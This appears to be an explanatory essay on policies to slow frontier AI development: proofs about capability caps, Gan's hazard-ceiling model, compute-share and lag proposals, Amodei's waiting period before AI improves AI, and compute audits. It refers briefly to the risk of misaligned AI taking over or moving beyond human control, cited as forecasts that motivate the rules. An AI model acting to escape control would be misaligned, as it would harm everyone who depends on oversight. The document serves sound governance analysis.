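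Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result than the cap. If the developer knows no more than the regulator, no rule can beat the regulator's own plan, and the cap does at least as well as that plan. If the developer knows more, the extra knowledge does no harm under the cap, because a developer that is more eager than society slows down voluntarily only when society would want it to.

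A tax doesn't guarantee this because the regulator doesn't know how much the developer stands to gain. The developer in the earlier example keeps 20 percent of the gain and bears 1 percent of the loss. A first-year charge of 15.2 for full scale, and proportionally less for a smaller scale, would make this developer choose exactly one third of full scale. But a developer who kept 30 percent of the gain would pay the charge and go to full scale, while one who kept 10 percent would not start at all. With a cap, all three would choose one third.

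A cap set by someone else also holds up better than a promise when the developer comes to expect larger benefits. If the developer expected a benefit of 1,000 instead of 100, it would be willing to pay the tax, but the cap would still stop it at one third. A higher estimate by the regulator, however, can raise the cap. In this example, the best cap is the benefit divided by the loss at full scale, so it rises to one half if the regulator comes to expect a benefit of 150, and disappears at 300. If the expected loss grows in proportion to the benefit, the cap stays the same.

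Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that avoids time inconsistency. Under other rules, a developer may change its pace to influence what the regulator does next, or the regulator may lose its reason to enforce the rule once the technology has advanced. For example, a rule could reward the developer for reaching the cap. If the regulator reconsidered, it would drop the reward, because without it the developer would be more likely to stop early on bad news.

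The proof assumes a single developer and a regulator that can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap without exception. It also assumes the regulator's values stay the same. A regulator that grew impatient, or gave in to voters who wanted the benefits sooner, could raise the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

### A ceiling and a deadline

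Gan considers a regulator that makes two promises. The first is that the monthly hazard will not exceed a ceiling. The second is a deadline: no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, which could overtake at any level, not just the last.

In Gan's scenario, the hazard ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, merely operating the strongest model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even if the companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments. The work would take at least 17.2 months, which is longer than the permitted delay of 12 months.

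Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months in all. If the productivity of safety research is below about 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises. Extra computing power doesn't help much. Moving all of it into safety research gives researchers 20 times as much as usual, but they learn only 2.74 times as fast.

By the same formula, a permitted delay of six months would require a productivity of 0.72, and a delay of two years would require only 0.41. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States' real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, not a few months of research. If so, a 12-month deadline may be stricter than necessary.

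### Learn first, then replay

The figure of 0.57 is a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for developing the AI. In Gan's practical plan, the companies stop improving their models for a year and put everything into safety research. They then follow the original development path, a year late.

This works because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year, the companies can repeat the original research with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, leaving the other seven eighths for safety research. Both promises can be kept if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario.

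The plan gives up 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is small only because most of the value comes later, when the models are better and computing power is far more plentiful. Few companies could survive 30 months without customers unless someone else paid for their computers. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value implies, another version of the plan starts with 7.5 months of learning and gives up 4.1 percent.

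Learning comes first because an early month usually protects more than a late one. If the companies later resume the same path, the value of a month's delay is

*rate of safety progress × hazard still ahead − monthly hazard of standing still*

At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. The first month of delay therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Later, the current model is itself dangerous and less hazard remains to be prevented, so from about month 16, another month of waiting makes things worse.

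Stronger models might make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, and early findings might not apply to later systems. Gan tests a case where productivity triples and half of the early knowledge loses its value. In that case, the best time to start a 12-month pause is a little after the ninth month. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, from 30 percent for a pause at the start to 27 percent.

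### How far to trust the numbers

The AI Futures Project judged, without measurements, that full speed carries a 75 percent risk and that a system of risk limits would reduce this to 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce that reduction. His "fitted productivity" therefore depends on both guesses and on treating the limits as a pause.

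Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a forecast of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When he uses such figures, his required productivities stay the same only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and everything else, including the ceiling, stayed the same, the minimum would fall from 17.2 months to about 10.5 and the required productivity to 0.35.

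The timing of the danger may matter more than the exact figures. At full speed, the hazard stays below the ceiling for the first 13 months and then rises far above it. A company that waited until then to slow down would have to do so when its models were most valuable. Slowing down might not be enough, because the model already in use could soon exceed the ceiling by itself. Learning first means slowing down at the start, when there is less to give up. But people would have to accept a year's delay while the danger was not yet obvious.

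### Four ways to slow AI companies

Gan took his rules partly from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, where the AI Futures Project lists four options for the United States government:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish;
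- a lag on AI research, so that companies may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier;
- a maximum risk, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest option and work towards the last, using either the minimum shares or the lag but not both. They consider the risk limit the best in principle, because a company could move faster whenever it had a strong case that doing so was safe. It would also give companies a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient. But the risk assessments would be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

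Fixed shares of computing power let a company predict roughly how much delay to expect, but the risk depends on how well safety research goes. Under a risk limit, the delay depends on that research and has no fixed end, which a company that expects enormous benefits will probably find harder to accept.

By November the group preferred to start by limiting how companies use computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power for research on new capabilities. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to prepare a more lasting policy.

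In their illustration of a similar reallocation, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Unlike Gan's plan, this gives customers more access to current AI while delaying future systems. Companies could keep earning money, which should make the rule easier to maintain when people expect large benefits.

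### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei proposes a law on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model for this purpose. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic is trying a shorter pause. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's promise that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei thinks even this delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one, and gives researchers more time to study the new model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

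A short wait has a limited effect because companies continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent.

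Lifland's figure for the longer wait also assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. If the law covered only significantly better models, a company could avoid the wait by splitting a large advance into small ones. The proposed wait therefore falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland still supports the trial, partly as practice.

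Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much less generous. He assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control and that nothing useful to the company happens during each wait. On those assumptions, six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless rivals do the same.

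Such voluntary steps are part of a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which he hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's progress also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the standard it sets is still "woefully inadequate". On Gould and Bostock's estimate, a rival that copied the 14-day wait would slow down by little more than a month.

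The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants it to begin only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) explains that Patel thinks using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't use it for that purpose. His version would also prevent companies from keeping their best models to themselves while using them to get further ahead.

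On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece). Reece contrasts this with Amodei's concern about speed. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, however, a cap on capability that rises as evidence improves is a speed limit.

### What someone would have to measure

Each rule depends on a measurement, and a developer that expects large benefits has a reason to influence it.

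| Rule | What someone has to measure | Where a developer could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit | How far the technology has advanced, and the evidence about its danger | The regulator's estimates of benefit and harm |
| Gan's ceiling and deadline | The hazard, the delay at each level of capability, and the least productive that safety research could be | The estimate of safety research's productivity |
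| Pause on improving models | Whether the company uses any computing power to train or improve them | The date when the pause ends |
| Shares of computing power | How much goes to customers, safety research and capabilities research | The classification of research |
| Nine-month lag | Which models do AI research, and when they finished training | Research on computers that nobody monitors |
| Waiting period | The same, and whether a new model is significantly more capable | The definition of a significant improvement |
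| Maximum monthly risk | The probability of catastrophe, and where AI is doing AI research | The assessors' judgment |

With a minimum share for safety research, auditors would not have to judge whether each project improved safety or capabilities, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results. A company would have little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety research, since its rivals could read the results.

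Almost any limit on the resources for AI research, even a waiting period that does not mention computing power, needs an audit of computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored computers. The audit could also be wrong. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but they think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

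elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on computing power as equal to or slightly better than lags. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long run, so they would ideally use both.

These limits have an advantage over a trigger that applies only once someone has established the danger. They put the burden of proof on the company that wants to go faster, so they stay in place when the evidence is doubtful. A risk ceiling loses some of this advantage if companies may continue until an assessor shows that they have exceeded it.

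Anthropic's 14-day wait has the right default, but it is an experiment that the company can end on its own. The benefits lost to the wait also grow as models become better researchers, because the wait keeps the newest model out of the work where it would help most. A legal minimum that only an outside agency could shorten would be harder to abandon, though the agency would face the same arguments about lost benefits and rivals.
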